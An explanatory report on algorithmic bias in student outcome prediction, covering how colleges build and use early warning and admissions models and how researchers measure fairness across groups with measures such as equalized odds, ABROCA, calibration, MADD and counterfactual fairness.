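# Algorithmic bias in learning analytics and student outcome prediction

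## How colleges and online courses predict student outcomes

Learning analytics is the collection and analysis of data about students and their study to understand or improve their learning. One of its most common uses is student outcome prediction, which estimates from past records the chance that a student will pass, stay enrolled or graduate. Colleges feed these estimates into early warning systems, which flag students whom staff should offer help. Prediction errors can make this help unfair because advisers have limited time. An hour spent with a flagged student who was doing fine is not available for a student the system overlooked. If the overlooked students come mostly from one group, the college has unintentionally moved help away from that group.

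### One prediction from start to finish

Kizilcec and Lee (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness in Education*, divide systems that predict student outcomes into measurement, model learning and action. All three steps are present at Centennial College, a public college in Ontario that began using its current Early Alert System in the 2022–23 academic year. For *This is not a data problem* (2024), McConvey and Guha, one of whom worked at the college, interviewed 33 people there in 2023, from students to vice presidents.

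Measurement means collecting the records of past students and choosing an outcome to predict. Centennial used nearly all the data it held as inputs: high school records, demographic details and, for students already on campus, grades, registrations and payments. The analyst who built the model described the outcome as the chance of graduating from the college, while a colleague described it as the chance that a student would persist or fail out. These are different targets, because a student can persist for three semesters and still not graduate.

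In the second step, the analyst loads the records into DataRobot, a commercial product that builds models automatically, and marks which column holds the outcome. The software cleans the data, fills in missing values, fits several kinds of model and recommends one. Fitting a model means searching for the rule that best reproduces past students' outcomes from their inputs. In logistic regression, the simplest common kind, the rule is a weighted sum, z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …, where each x is one of the student's inputs and each b is a weight, and the predicted chance is p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Random forests and gradient boosting, which *Stabilising Learner Trajectories* (2025) also lists as typical choices, combine many decision trees, each a chain of yes-or-no questions about the student. Centennial's model was some group of trees, but the analyst could not see much more than that. The analyst would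 not disclose the model's accuracy to the researchers, except to say it was "more than half".

A model can fit past records closely and still predict new ones badly, so careful builders test it on records they held back. In *Fairness Theatre* (2026), McConvey, Zhai and colleagues built a research copy of an Ontario college's system from 168,550 records of first-semester students. They used half the records to fit the model, a quarter to adjust its scores to match observed success rates, and the last quarter to test it. Even a test on held-back records misleads if an input partly reveals the outcome. *CAPIRE Intervention Lab* (2025) gives the example of registration for the final exam. Students who have already left do not register, so a model that uses this input does very well on old records but is useless in the third week of term, when nobody has registered yet.

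The fitted model gives each new student a score. Centennial scores applicants before they arrive and rescores students every semester, with separate models for different stages of study. For applicants, the most predictive inputs were season of application, age and program, but only in combination. This surprised the advising team, who had their own rules of thumb and could not work out why the season mattered. For students with some college record, grade point average was the most important input.

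A threshold is the cut-off score that determines which students an adviser should contact. Centennial sorts its scores into red, yellow and green, and advisers see only the color, so they can't tell a student just inside the red group from one deep inside it. *Beyond Compliance* (2026) describes a simpler, hypothetical system in which a first-year course gives each student a weekly risk score from 0 to 100, based on four indicators: no login for seven days, two missing assignments, attendance below 75 percent, and a course average below 70 percent. A score of 60 or more puts the student on an adviser's dashboard, and the adviser has 48 hours to send a message. If the cut-off were 50, the adviser would write more messages and overlook fewer struggling students, and a college with two advisers could reasonably choose a different cut-off from one with twenty.

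At Centennial, the colors go into the software where advisers keep student records, and advisers decide how to respond. They found the color alone hard to act on, because a red student might have falling grades or might just have started in winter, so the team built a separate dashboard to look for reasons. McConvey and colleagues describe working from a list of flagged students in a composite scene based on earlier fieldwork. An adviser has a month to get through forty names. One is a first-generation student who is doing well but was flagged mainly because of her postal code and funding source. Another student, who is struggling and studying in his third language, isn't on the list because the model gave him a good score based on earlier international students, most of whom finished.

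### What the models predict, and when

Early warning systems for single courses make the shortest-term predictions. While a course is under way, they predict whether a student will fail it, using data from the gradebook and the learning management system, the software through which students get readings and hand in work. Purdue University piloted one of the first, Course Signals, in 2007. According to *From Precision Medicine to Precision Education* (Dutta, 2026), it combined grades, academic history, demographic characteristics and activity in the learning management system, and put a red, yellow or green signal on each student's course page. The instructor was supposed to follow up. Purdue's earlier paper warnings from faculty had often arrived too late to be useful.

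The main difficulty is predicting outcomes early enough to help, since a prediction in the last week is easy but comes too late to be useful. *Temporal and Between-Group Variability in College Dropout Prediction* (2024) reviews several earlier systems, including one that predicted final grades with about 94 percent accuracy by week six, using inputs that included practice assessments and online activity. Others used e-book logs and students' connections to the Wi-Fi network. Online universities can predict more from graded work alone because they have so much of it. *Early Detection of At-Risk Students Using Machine Learning* (2024) describes a system at one such university that used students' graded activities so far to predict whether they would pass or fail.

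Dropout and graduation models predict outcomes years ahead. They start with enrollment records and add grades as they arrive, and colleges usually use them to decide which students an adviser should see this term. Centennial's system is of this type, as is the one Georgia State University launched in 2012. According to Dutta, Georgia State's system checks more than 40,000 undergraduates every day against roughly 800 risk factors and alerts an adviser when a student goes off course. Some of these systems also use financial records and advising notes, according to Insight Into Academia's *The Power of Prediction*.

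A college may predict first-term grades so that it can place new students in the right mathematics course or offer tutoring from the first week. It has no grades of its own at that point, so the model uses high school grades, test scores and other information from the application. The predicted outcome is a number on a scale instead of a yes or no. Kizilcec and Lee give the examples of linear regression for predicting a grade average and a random forest for predicting graduation on time. The college can still set a threshold on the predicted grade and flag everyone below it.

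Unlike colleges, providers of open online courses often know almost nothing about learners beforehand, because anyone can join. They do have a log of every video, quiz attempt and forum visit. Models use these logs to predict who will stop taking part, sometimes within days of the start, and learners who are flagged are more likely to get an automatic email than a conversation. Most people who sign up never finish, which affects how to interpret any accuracy figure, as explained below.

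Online tutoring software makes smaller and much more frequent predictions. After each answer, it estimates the chance that the student has mastered the skill and uses that estimate to choose the next exercise. Kizilcec and Lee point out that such a system may skip a whole module it estimates a student has already mastered, with or without telling the student. No adviser reviews the prediction before the software acts on it. Students whose mastery it overestimates move on before they are ready, while those whose mastery it underestimates are kept on material they already know.

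Admissions is the use with the highest stakes, because a prediction can keep an applicant out. Nielsen, Raaschou-Pedersen and colleagues (2025) tested such predictions in *Trading off performance and human oversight in algorithmic policy*, using national records from Denmark, where 25 to 30 percent of students drop out and universities rank most applicants by their high school average. They trained models to predict who would complete a degree, using only grades and enrollment details from before the start of study. They measured the models by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen student who completes a degree above one who does not. Guessing gives 0.5. Ranking by grade average, adjusted for program, reached at most 0.646. Logistic regression on more detailed grade information reached 0.685, and a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, reached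 0.696. The researchers then simulated admitting a tenth fewer of the applicants who got in on their grade average. The students the models would have rejected had a completion rate at least 9.8 percentage points lower than those the grade ranking would have rejected.

The models did better than the current rule but were still not very good, which is true of predictions made before arrival more generally. An AUC of 0.696 means that the model ranks the wrong student higher in about three of every ten such pairs. Adding all the researchers' other data, including family background and human assessments, raised the best AUC only to 0.705. A wrong score also does very different harm depending on how it is used. A low score denies an applicant a place, whereas in an early warning system it leads to an offer of help for an enrolled student.

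Research on these uses is growing quickly, and most of it is about building the models. *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Sustainable Tutoring and Dropout Prevention in Higher Education* (Fierro Saltos et al., 2025) reviews 63 empirical studies of university students published since 2019, selected from 7,623 database records. Decision trees, random forests and neural networks are the most common models. Their inputs include grades, attendance and logs of online activity, and some studies add questionnaire measures such as motivation or anxiety.

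### How widely colleges use them, and who sells them

Good figures on how many colleges use predictive analytics are scarce. The best recent ones for the United States come from the *2026 Survey of Campus Chief Technology/Information Officers* (Flaherty and Custer, 2026), which the trade publication Inside Higher Ed ran with Hanover Research in March and April 2026. Of the technology chiefs who answered, 54 percent reported that their institution used predictive analytics to identify at-risk students early, 55 percent to predict enrollment and retention, and 35 percent to cut the rate of failing grades and withdrawals. Only 17 percent reported no use of predictive analytics for student success. Early alert tools were more common, at 72 percent, but that category is wider, since an alert tool may only pass on a concern that an instructor typed in.

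The survey went to 2,379 people and 130 replied, a response rate of 6 percent. The stated margin of error of 8 points accounts for random sampling error, but not for the possibility that colleges with more to report were more likely to reply. "More than half" is probably accurate as a rough description of the institutions that answered, but less reliable for American colleges as a whole.

Having a system also doesn't mean a college uses it well, and opinions on how well colleges use their data vary by role. In the same survey, 69 percent of technology chiefs agreed at least somewhat that their institution uses data effectively to support student success. About half a year earlier, *2025 Survey of College and University Student Success Administrators* (Flaherty, 2025) reported that just 35 percent of student support administrators rated their institution highly effective at using such data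 in decisions. Part of the gap arises because the two questions used different standards. Still, *The Priority?* (Flaherty, 2026) reports that the November 2026 edition of the administrators' survey, with 271 respondents, again found many institutions struggling to collect and use student data and to find the staff to act on it.

Most colleges buy these systems. McConvey and colleagues distinguish complete platforms that deliver finished predictions, such as EAB's Navigate360 and the products of Civitas Learning, from general model-building tools that a college's analysts run on its own data, such as DataRobot and H2O.ai. The market for complete platforms looks fairly concentrated. EAB has at least six entries in a product list in ListEdTech's *Keeping Students Thriving through Graduation*, including Navigate and several versions of Starfish. The supplier of a complete platform has normally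 chosen the inputs, the outcome and the type of model before the college sees any scores. The college mostly sets the threshold and decides what its staff do with the list of flagged students.

Newer systems try to get help to students sooner after flagging them. Bay (2026) reports in *5 Ways AI Is Reshaping Student Success* that Austin Community College in Texas began rolling out a platform to roughly 46,000 students in autumn 2026, with an $875,000 grant from the Trellis Foundation. The college's chancellor, Russell Lowery-Hart, complains that ordinary early alerts leave too many steps before a student gets help. He wants a poor grade to trigger an immediate offer of tutoring times. If that works as planned, advisers will no longer review routine cases, and errors in the flags will reach students directly.

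### The four possible results of a flag

Whatever the outcome, a threshold divides students by whether they are predicted to have it, and they can later be divided by whether they did. For example, a hypothetical college might have 1,000 new students, of whom 300 will fail or leave.

| | Goes on to fail or leave (300) | Goes on to succeed (700) |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged (320)** | 180 correctly flagged | 140 wrongly flagged |
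| **Not flagged (680)** | 120 missed | 560 correctly left alone |

The wrongly flagged rate is the share of successful students whom the system flagged, here 140 of 700, or 20 percent. The missed rate is the share of failing or departing students whom the system did not flag, here 120 of 300, or 40 percent. The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome, here 30 percent for failing or leaving.

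Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other, and only a better model can reduce both at once. Suppose the college lowers the threshold and now catches 240 of the 300, but also flags 280 of the 700 successful students. The missed rate falls to 20 percent, the wrongly flagged rate doubles to 40 percent, and the advisers' list grows from 320 names to 520.

The share of flagged students who will actually leave depends on the base rate, the proportion of all students who leave. Suppose the system has the same error rates, 20 and 40 percent, at a second college of 1,000 students, where only 100 will leave. It flags 60 of those 100 and 180 of the 900 others, so 25 percent of flagged students will leave, compared with 56 percent at the first college, even though the error rates are the same. Base rates differ a good deal between groups as well as between institutions. The Danish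 figure is 25 to 30 percent, and Fierro Saltos and colleagues cite dropout of up to 50 percent in some Latin American programs. Accuracy figures can also mislead without the base rate. In a course that 94 percent of students pass, a system that flags nobody is right 94 percent of the time.

Support programs complicate every measure of how accurate these predictions are. If an adviser helps a flagged student and the student stays, the flag counts as an error. McConvey and colleagues note that their college had run support programs for years without keeping usable records of who took part, so some of the outcomes in their data already include the effects of help.

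Researchers disagree about which outcome counts as positive when they report false positives and false negatives. In a review chapter for the OECD, Baker, Hawn and Lee treat being at risk as positive, so a false positive is a student who gets help without needing it. McConvey and colleagues use the term for a struggling student who never reaches an adviser's list, but they switch to treating at-risk as positive when they compute AUC. From here on, this report gives all such figures as wrongly flagged rates and missed rates, whichever outcome the original paper treated as positive. When at-risk is positive, recall is the share of failing students whom the system flags, or 100 percent minus the missed rate. Precision is the share of flagged students who go on to fail. It fell from 56 to 25 percent between the two invented colleges, and calculating it requires the base rate and the missed rate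 as well as the wrongly flagged rate.

### Two senses of algorithmic bias

In the narrow sense of "algorithmic bias", a model is biased if it works systematically differently for different groups of students. Researchers look for this bias by grouping students by a sensitive attribute, such as race, gender, age or disability, and comparing the model's errors in each group. They can compare errors in several ways, which can conflict. Baker and colleagues give the example of a dropout model whose recall is 20 percent lower for a historically disadvantaged group, so many students in that group who need help will not get it. If the precision is lower instead, many students in the group will get help they do not need.

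The broad sense of algorithmic bias covers any unfair harm that comes from building or using the system. Baker and colleagues divide these harms into allocative and representational. Allocative harms come from unfairly withholding or distributing a good, such as an advising appointment or a college place. Representational harms come from portraying a group negatively. A system that repeatedly sends first-generation students warnings that they are likely to fail might do this even if its error rates are the same for every group.

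A model can be biased in one sense but not the other. A model that predicts enrollment less accurately for one group is biased in the narrow sense, but it does that group's students very little harm if the college uses it only to plan how many rooms it needs. Conversely, Baker and colleagues describe a model of school violence trained on records in which staff wrote up Black students for behavior they let pass in others. Comparing the model's error rates between groups would not reliably expose this problem, because the comparison would treat the same prejudiced records as the truth.

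Baker and colleagues grant that the other forms can be highly problematic, but they use the narrow sense in their review because the published research in education has concentrated on differences in how well models perform.

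## How researchers measure whether a model treats groups equally

Researchers who look for bias in this narrow sense can choose from several measures, and a model can look fair by one and badly unfair by another.

To illustrate the measures, suppose a college's early warning system scores two groups of students and applies the same threshold to everyone. Group A has 1,000 students, of whom 300 drop out. Group B has 200, of whom 100 drop out.

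| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Dropouts flagged | 240 of 300 | 80 of 100 |
| Successful students flagged | 140 of 700 | 20 of 100 |
| Missed rate | 20% | 20% |
| Wrongly flagged rate | 20% | 20% |
| Share of the group flagged | 38% | 50% |
| Precision (share of flags that are right) | 63% | 80% |

In the formulas below, P(x | y) means the share of students in situation y who are also in situation x. For example, P(flagged | succeeds, A) is the wrongly flagged rate in group A.

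### Gaps in error rates and equalized odds

The simplest check subtracts one group's error rates from the other's:

wrongly flagged gap = P(flagged | succeeds, A) − P(flagged | succeeds, B)

missed gap = P(not flagged | drops out, A) − P(not flagged | drops out, B)

The missed rate is the chance that the system fails to alert an adviser about a student who is about to leave. The wrongly flagged rate is the chance that a student who is doing fine gets an unnecessary call. *Assessing the Fairness of Graduation Predictions* compares both error rates and overall accuracy by race and gender at a public four-year university.

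Equalized odds, defined in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), requires both gaps to be zero. *Evaluation of group fairness measures in student performance prediction problems* (Le Quy, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) adds the sizes of the two gaps to get a single number, which ranges from 0 (no difference) to 2. The invented system scores 0.

That result holds only at the threshold the college uses. Gardner, Brooks and Baker (2019), in *Evaluating the Fairness of Predictive Student Models Through Slicing Analysis*, object that researchers often test a model before anyone has chosen a threshold, and that different kinds of help require different thresholds. A useless system can also satisfy equalized odds. If it flags nobody, the wrongly flagged rate is 0 percent and the missed rate is 100 percent in every group.

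### From the ROC curve to ABROCA

At each threshold, a group has two rates, the share of its dropouts the system catches and the share of its successful students it wrongly flags. At the lowest threshold the system flags everyone, so both rates are 100%. At the highest it flags no one, so both are zero. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the two rates for every threshold, with the wrongly flagged rate, x, on the horizontal axis and the share of dropouts caught on the vertical axis. A good model's curve climbs steeply at the left because the model catches many dropouts while wrongly flagging few successful students. The curve of a model that guesses follows the diagonal.

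The area under this curve is the AUC, and the AUC gap is the difference between two groups' areas:

AUC gap = ∫₀¹ [ROC_A(x) − ROC_B(x)] dx

A lower AUC for group B means that the model is worse at distinguishing future dropouts from other students in that group. But two groups can have the same AUC even when their ROC curves are quite different. Suppose A's curve is 0.05 above B's over the left half of the plot and 0.05 below it over the right half, so the differences in area, +0.025 and −0.025, cancel. A college with few advisers would use a high threshold, which corresponds to the left of the plot. There, at the same false positive rate, the model catches five more of every hundred dropouts in group A than in group B.

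Gardner and colleagues therefore proposed taking the absolute value before adding up:

ABROCA = ∫₀¹ |ROC_A(x) − ROC_B(x)| dx

In the example with the crossing curves, ABROCA is 0.05. It is 0 when the curves coincide and 0.5 when the model is perfect for one group and no better than chance for the other. The paper gives 0.5 to 1 as the practical range, but that is the range of AUC. A researcher who knows which part of the curve a college will use can integrate over just that part. The calculation needs only a ranking of students and their outcomes, so it also works for rules that don't use a model. Nielsen and colleagues applied it to Denmark's existing admission criteria as well as to their own models, and found the two about equally fair by sex, socioeconomic status and whether students were Danish natives.

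ABROCA takes the absolute value of the gap between two groups' ROC curves, so it does not show which group is worse off. In *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, Borchers and Baker (2025) found that chance inflates it in small samples. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) therefore gives a significance test with every value.

A less obvious weakness is that each curve depends only on how the model ranks students within their own group. If the model added 0.3 to the risk score of every student in group B, B's curve and ABROCA would stay the same, but the college's single threshold would flag many more of B's successful students. For the same reason, two groups can reach the point where their curves cross at different thresholds, so that point does not always correspond to one threshold with equalized odds, although Gardner and colleagues describe it that way.

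ABROCA also doesn't depend on base rates, because each axis of the plot measures a rate among only dropouts or only successful students. If the invented system produced only flags, each group's curve would be two straight lines meeting at a wrongly flagged rate of 0.2 and a catch rate of 0.8. The AUC would be 0.80 in both groups and ABROCA would be 0, even though a flag is right 63 percent of the time in one group and 80 percent in the other.

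### The test on 44 online courses

Gardner and colleagues used ABROCA to compare how well five models predicted dropout for men and women in 44 open online courses. They rebuilt the models from two earlier studies. Three used seven counts of student activity, and two used 191 inputs, including assignment results and the language of forum posts. Each model used data from the first three weeks of a course to predict whether a learner would still be there in the last week. The researchers trained the models on earlier runs of each course, with about 3.1 million learners in all, and tested them on the latest run, with about 1.1 million. The platforms' data did not include gender, so the researchers inferred it from first names and left out learners whose gender was unclear from their names.

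| Model | Mean ABROCA | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.035 | 0.669 |
| LSTM (a neural network for sequences) | 0.035 | 0.653 |
| Support vector machine | 0.031 | 0.693 |
| Classification tree | 0.028 | 0.715 |
| Naive Bayes (a simple probability model) | 0.018 | 0.558 |

The classification tree had the best AUC and a lower ABROCA than the three models built on activity counts. Naive Bayes had the lowest ABROCA, but its AUC was 0.558, not much better than guessing. Two ROC curves that are close to the diagonal are also close to each other, so a low ABROCA means little unless the AUC is decent.

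For all five models, ABROCA was larger in courses with a very high share of men and in those where men made up less than about 45 percent of students. ABROCA also varied strongly between individual courses. In one business course, it was 0.043 for the neural network and 0.013 for the classification tree. The neural network's ROC curves for men and women crossed at four points in that course but were well apart over much of the rest of their range, so a researcher who checked equalized odds at only one threshold could easily have missed the difference.

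Across all pairs of course and model, the correlation between AUC and ABROCA was 0.029, which is indistinguishable from zero. Gardner and colleagues conclude that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and fairness. That is reasonable for the five models they studied, but it is weaker evidence about what happens when a college deliberately narrows one model's gaps, because they did not test that.

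### Precision, calibration and statistical parity

Error rates start from what a student eventually does and look back at the flag. Advisers are in the opposite position, since they have the flag and do not yet know the outcome. Equal precision, which statisticians call predictive parity, requires a flag to be equally trustworthy in each group:

P(drops out | flagged, A) = P(drops out | flagged, B)

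The invented system fails this test because its precision is 63 percent for group A and 80 percent for the other group. An adviser who noticed might reasonably take flags on group A less seriously, which would hurt the students in A who would in fact drop out. But precision only covers the students who are flagged. If the system flagged only the five surest cases in a group and all five left, its precision there would be perfect, even though every other dropout got no call.

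Calibration extends the same idea from flags to scores. For every score s, it requires

P(drops out | score s, A) = P(drops out | score s, B) = s

so that a 30 percent risk means 30 percent for everyone. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, uses a looser version that needs only the first of the two equalities. A researcher can check calibration by plotting predicted against actual rates, as Nielsen and colleagues did for completion in Denmark. The weakness is that a calibrated model may say almost nothing about individuals. Suppose the model gave every student in group A a score of 30 percent and every student in group B a score of 50 percent. Both groups would be perfectly calibrated. With a threshold of 40 percent, the college would then flag all of B and none of A.

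Statistical parity leaves outcomes out and requires the same share of each group to be flagged:

P(flagged | A) = P(flagged | B)

Here the shares are 38 and 50 percent. Parity means that a student's group does not change the overall chance of hearing from an adviser. A college can check parity on the day it makes the list, without waiting years to see who graduates. It can also achieve parity with a very poor method, such as flagging 38 percent of group B at random.

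Researchers disagree about whether statistical parity is a sensible goal for student prediction. Gardner and colleagues argue against it because women really did drop out more often than men in some online data science courses. A system held to parity could not reflect this difference, so it would send too little help to women. Verger, Fan and colleagues argue in *A Comprehensive Study on Evaluating and Mitigating Algorithmic Unfairness* that hidden historical biases affect educational records in complicated ways, so the recorded outcome is a poor standard of fairness. Both arguments are sound as far as they go, but they make opposite assumptions about whether dropout records are a good guide to who needs help.

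### Why unequal base rates make the criteria conflict

A model can almost never meet all these requirements at once when the groups have different base rates. Two papers established this at about the same time, both prompted by a dispute over COMPAS, a score that American courts used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be rated high risk. Defenders of the score replied that it was calibrated and that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups. Chouldechova showed that the two findings were compatible, and that one followed from the other because the groups reoffended at different rates, 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants.

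Her argument rests on an identity that links the four quantities already in use here. Write b for the base rate, q for precision, m for the missed rate and w for the wrongly flagged rate. Then

w = [b / (1 − b)] × [(1 − q) / q] × (1 − m)

This gives 0.43 × 0.58 × 0.8 = 0.20 in group A and 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 in group B. The first factor depends only on the base rate and differs between the groups, so w, m and q cannot all be equal across them.

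If the college wants flags on group A to be right 80 percent of the time, as they are for group B, without missing more of A's dropouts, it can wrongly flag only 8.6 percent of A's successful students, or 60 instead of 140. That would take a better model for group A, and a successful student in group B would then be more than twice as likely as one in group A to get an unnecessary flag. The college could instead let the share of correct flags in group B fall to 63 percent, the same as in group A, but it would then wrongly flag about 47 of B's 100 successful students.

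Statistical parity also conflicts with equal error rates. To flag 50 percent of group A, the college must flag 500 students, but only 300 will drop out. However good the model is, it will wrongly flag at least 200 students, or 29 percent of those who would succeed. If the college instead flags only 38 percent of group B, it flags 76 students when 100 will drop out, so it misses at least 24.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores, with no threshold involved. They looked for a model that is calibrated in each group, gives future dropouts the same average score in both groups, and gives successful students the same average score in both groups. (They write in general terms of people who do or do not have some property.) A short calculation shows the difficulty. Let u be the average score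 of a group's successful students and v the average score of its dropouts. If the scores are calibrated, the group's overall average equals its base rate, so (1 − b)u + bv = b, which rearranges to

u / (1 − v) = b / (1 − b)

The right-hand side is 0.43 for group A and 1 for group B, so u and v cannot both be the same in the two groups. If dropouts average a score of 60 percent in both groups, successful students must average 17 percent in A and 40 percent in B. Successful students in B therefore have, on average, more than twice the risk score of successful students in A, even though the scores are calibrated in both groups.

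The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the model predicts perfectly, so that u is 0 and v is 1. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that scores can come close to meeting all three conditions only when the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The theorem covers any way of assigning scores, so it would still apply if a college replaced the software with experienced advisers.

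The measures also disagree on real student data. Le Quy and colleagues trained six models on each of five education datasets and calculated seven fairness measures for each model. In the largest dataset, which covered 20,798 American law students, the models predicted who would pass the bar exam, and the researchers compared the results for white and non-white students. Naive Bayes had the lowest ABROCA of the six models, 0.032, but it predicted a pass for white students 52 percentage points more often than for non-white students, and its equalized odds figure was 0.81. A support vector machine had the highest ABROCA, 0.083, but an equalized odds figure of only 0.017. It did so well on equalized odds because it predicted that nearly everyone would pass, which left little room for its error rates to differ between the groups.

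In a smaller dataset from Portuguese schools, Le Quy and colleagues also varied the pass mark from 4 to 16 out of 20 while keeping the students and the method the same. As the pass mark rose, a decision tree tended to look fairer by equalized odds and ABROCA and less fair by statistical parity.

A college therefore has to decide which error it most wants to avoid, and that depends on what a flag leads to. Chouldechova works out the harm for cases where a high-risk score brings a harsher penalty, and notes that some risk scores exist to direct help instead. Early warning systems normally direct help, so the missed rate is probably the one to equalize first, because missed students don't get help, while wrong flags mostly take up advisers' time. In admissions, where a wrong flag can lose an applicant a place, the wrongly flagged rate would come first.

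### Comparing scores instead of errors

All the group measures so far, except statistical parity, depend on comparing predictions with outcomes. Verger, Lallé and colleagues, in *Is Your Model “MADD”?*, proposed a measure that leaves outcomes out and compares the scores themselves. To calculate the Model Absolute Density Distance, or MADD, a researcher divides the range of scores into narrow bins, finds the share of each group that falls into each bin, and adds up the differences:

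MADD = Σₖ |share of A in bin k − share of B in bin k|

MADD runs from 0, when both groups have the same distribution of scores, to 2, when the groups have no bin in common. With only two bins, flagged and not flagged, the invented example gives a rough MADD of |0.38 − 0.50| + |0.62 − 0.50| = 0.24. Splitting those bins more finely can raise this value but not lower it. A MADD of 0 is a strict form of statistical parity, because groups with the same distribution of scores have equal shares flagged at every threshold.

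Verger and colleagues tested MADD on records from the Open University, a British distance-learning institution. They used one social science course, in which 88 percent of students were women, and one science and technology course, in which 82 percent were men. After excluding students who had withdrawn, they trained four common models to predict who would pass, and compared the results by gender, disability and the poverty of the area where students lived. In the social science course, logistic regression had an ABROCA of 0.03 for poverty, among the lowest values they found, but a MADD of 1.85, close to the maximum. A decision tree with the same ABROCA had a MADD of 0.85.

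The shift described earlier is a likely explanation. The models had the poverty variable as an input, and logistic regression can use it to raise or lower a whole group's scores while barely changing the order of students within the group. ABROCA therefore stays small even though the two groups' scores hardly overlap. MADD does not show the direction of the shift, so Verger and colleagues also plotted the scores. In that course, three of the four models gave lower chances of passing to students from less deprived areas, the reverse of what most people would have guessed.

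The value of MADD depends partly on the width of the bins. Wide bins hide differences within each bin. If the bins are extremely narrow and a model gives finely graded scores, few students share a bin, and MADD rises toward 2 even if the model treats the groups alike. This hardly affects models that give only a few distinct scores, such as decision trees. In the follow-up paper, Verger and colleagues proved that a suitable range of widths exists and wrote a program that finds it by checking where MADD is most stable. When they recalculated the social science results this way, seven of the twelve values stayed the same and the other five changed by about 1.3 percent on average.

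The original paper presents MADD as a way to detect errors that harm one group more than another, even when error rates are equal. This claims too much, because MADD is calculated without outcomes and so cannot identify errors. In the invented example, a perfect model would give every dropout a score of 1 and everyone else a score of 0. That would put 30 percent of group A and 50 percent of group B in the top bin, for a MADD of 0.40, which is worse than the 0.24 for the system that makes mistakes. Verger and colleagues accept part of this criticism in the follow-up. They recommend MADD where researchers distrust the recorded outcomes, and a measure based on error rates where a difference between the groups is acceptable. They also advise checking that a model predicts well before using MADD to choose between models.

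### Fairness to individual students

A model may treat two groups equally on average and still treat two nearly identical students very differently. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, who used university admission as an example, proposed that similar individuals should receive similar treatment. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) gives the rule as an inequality that must hold for every pair of people i and j:

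D(prediction for i, prediction for j) ≤ d(i, j)

D is the difference between the predictions for two people, and d is the distance between those people in the respects that matter for the task. The predictions are fair under this measure if D is no larger than d. Suppose a college decides that only grade average matters and measures distance as a fraction of the 0-to-4 scale. Students with averages of 3.0 and 3.2 are then 0.05 apart. Risk scores of 30 and 33 percent would be fair to them because the scores differ by only 0.03, but scores of 30 and 45 percent would be unfair because they differ by 0.15.

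The result depends on how the college defines the distance d. If it adds hours of paid work to the distance, two students with the same grades may no longer be similar, and the model may treat them differently. Gardner and colleagues point out that finding a suitable distance is no easier than defining fairness. Individual fairness also does not guarantee fairness between groups. If more students in group B arrive with low grades, a system that treats equal grades equally will still flag more of B. Dwork and colleagues propose a modified method that achieves statistical parity while treating similar people as similarly as possible.

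Counterfactual fairness compares a student with a hypothetical version of the same student. In the definition of Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, a decision is fair to someone if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different demographic group. Formally, for a student with characteristics x in group a, and for any other group a′,

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

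Ŷ is the prediction, A is the sensitive attribute, the arrow means "set to", and U is everything about the student that the data do not record. The calculation needs a causal graph, a diagram of which variables affect which others. The researcher first works out what unrecorded background would fit the student's record, then changes the sensitive attribute and uses the graph to recalculate everything it affects, such as earlier schooling. Finally, the researcher runs the model on the altered record and compares the new prediction with the original. Changing only the entry for gender or disability would not be enough, because the rest of the record would still reflect the original value.

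Kim and Kim (2025), in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Machine Learning Models on Educational Datasets*, applied the idea to four public datasets: the American law students, one Open University course, and Portuguese school pupils in mathematics (395 pupils) and in Portuguese (649). The sensitive attributes were race and gender for the law students, disability at the Open University, and gender in the schools. Kim and Kim used an existing causal graph for the law students and had an algorithm estimate one from the data for each of the other datasets. They compared three versions of each model: one that used the sensitive attribute, one that left it out, and a counterfactual version that left out the attribute and, except in the law school data, every variable that the graph showed it affecting.

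They measured fairness mainly by the distance between the two groups' predictions, roughly how far one group's predictions would have to move to match the other's. The counterfactual version had the smallest distance in every dataset:

| Dataset | With the attribute | Attribute left out | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law school | 1.034 | 0.469 | 0.129 |
| Open University | 0.072 | 0.034 | 0.034 |
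| School mathematics | 0.725 | 0.736 | 0.116 |
| School Portuguese | 0.753 | 0.634 | 0.105 |

Leaving out the sensitive attribute did not make the mathematics predictions fairer, because other variables carried the same information. For the Open University data, it produced most of the improvement. When Kim and Kim dropped disability, ABROCA fell from 0.102 to 0.022 and MADD from 0.587 to 0.319. In the counterfactual version, they fell further, to 0.018 and 0.276.

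The loss of accuracy varied widely. It was modest for the law students. At the Open University, the AUC of a random forest fell from 0.72 to 0.65. In school mathematics, the typical error of linear regression rose from 2.0 to 4.2 points on a 20-point scale. Kim and Kim infer that the models had relied heavily on information related to gender, but the version without gender was just as accurate as the version with it. A more plausible reason is that the graph had gender affecting study time, and study time affecting the first-period grade, so the counterfactual model could not use study time, absences or either earlier grade. A final grade is much harder to predict without the earlier grades, whatever role gender plays.

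The distances in the table also do not test counterfactual fairness directly. They compare one group with another, whereas counterfactual fairness compares each student with an altered version of the same student. Researchers disagree about whether counterfactual fairness is basically the same as demographic parity (another name for statistical parity). *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) responds to a paper that argued it is. In the simplest case, where nothing else influences both the sensitive attribute and the inputs, a model that uses only variables the attribute does not affect is counterfactually fair and also gives both groups the same spread of scores. In the invented example, such a model would have to flag equal shares of A and B, although 30 percent of one and 50 percent of the other drop out.

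The causal graphs are the weakest part of the study. The algorithm assumes continuous variables, but gender and disability each have only two values in these data, and 395 pupils is a small sample for estimating causal relationships among about thirty variables. If the graph had contained no path from gender to earlier grades, the mathematics model could have kept those grades and would probably have recovered most of the lost accuracy.

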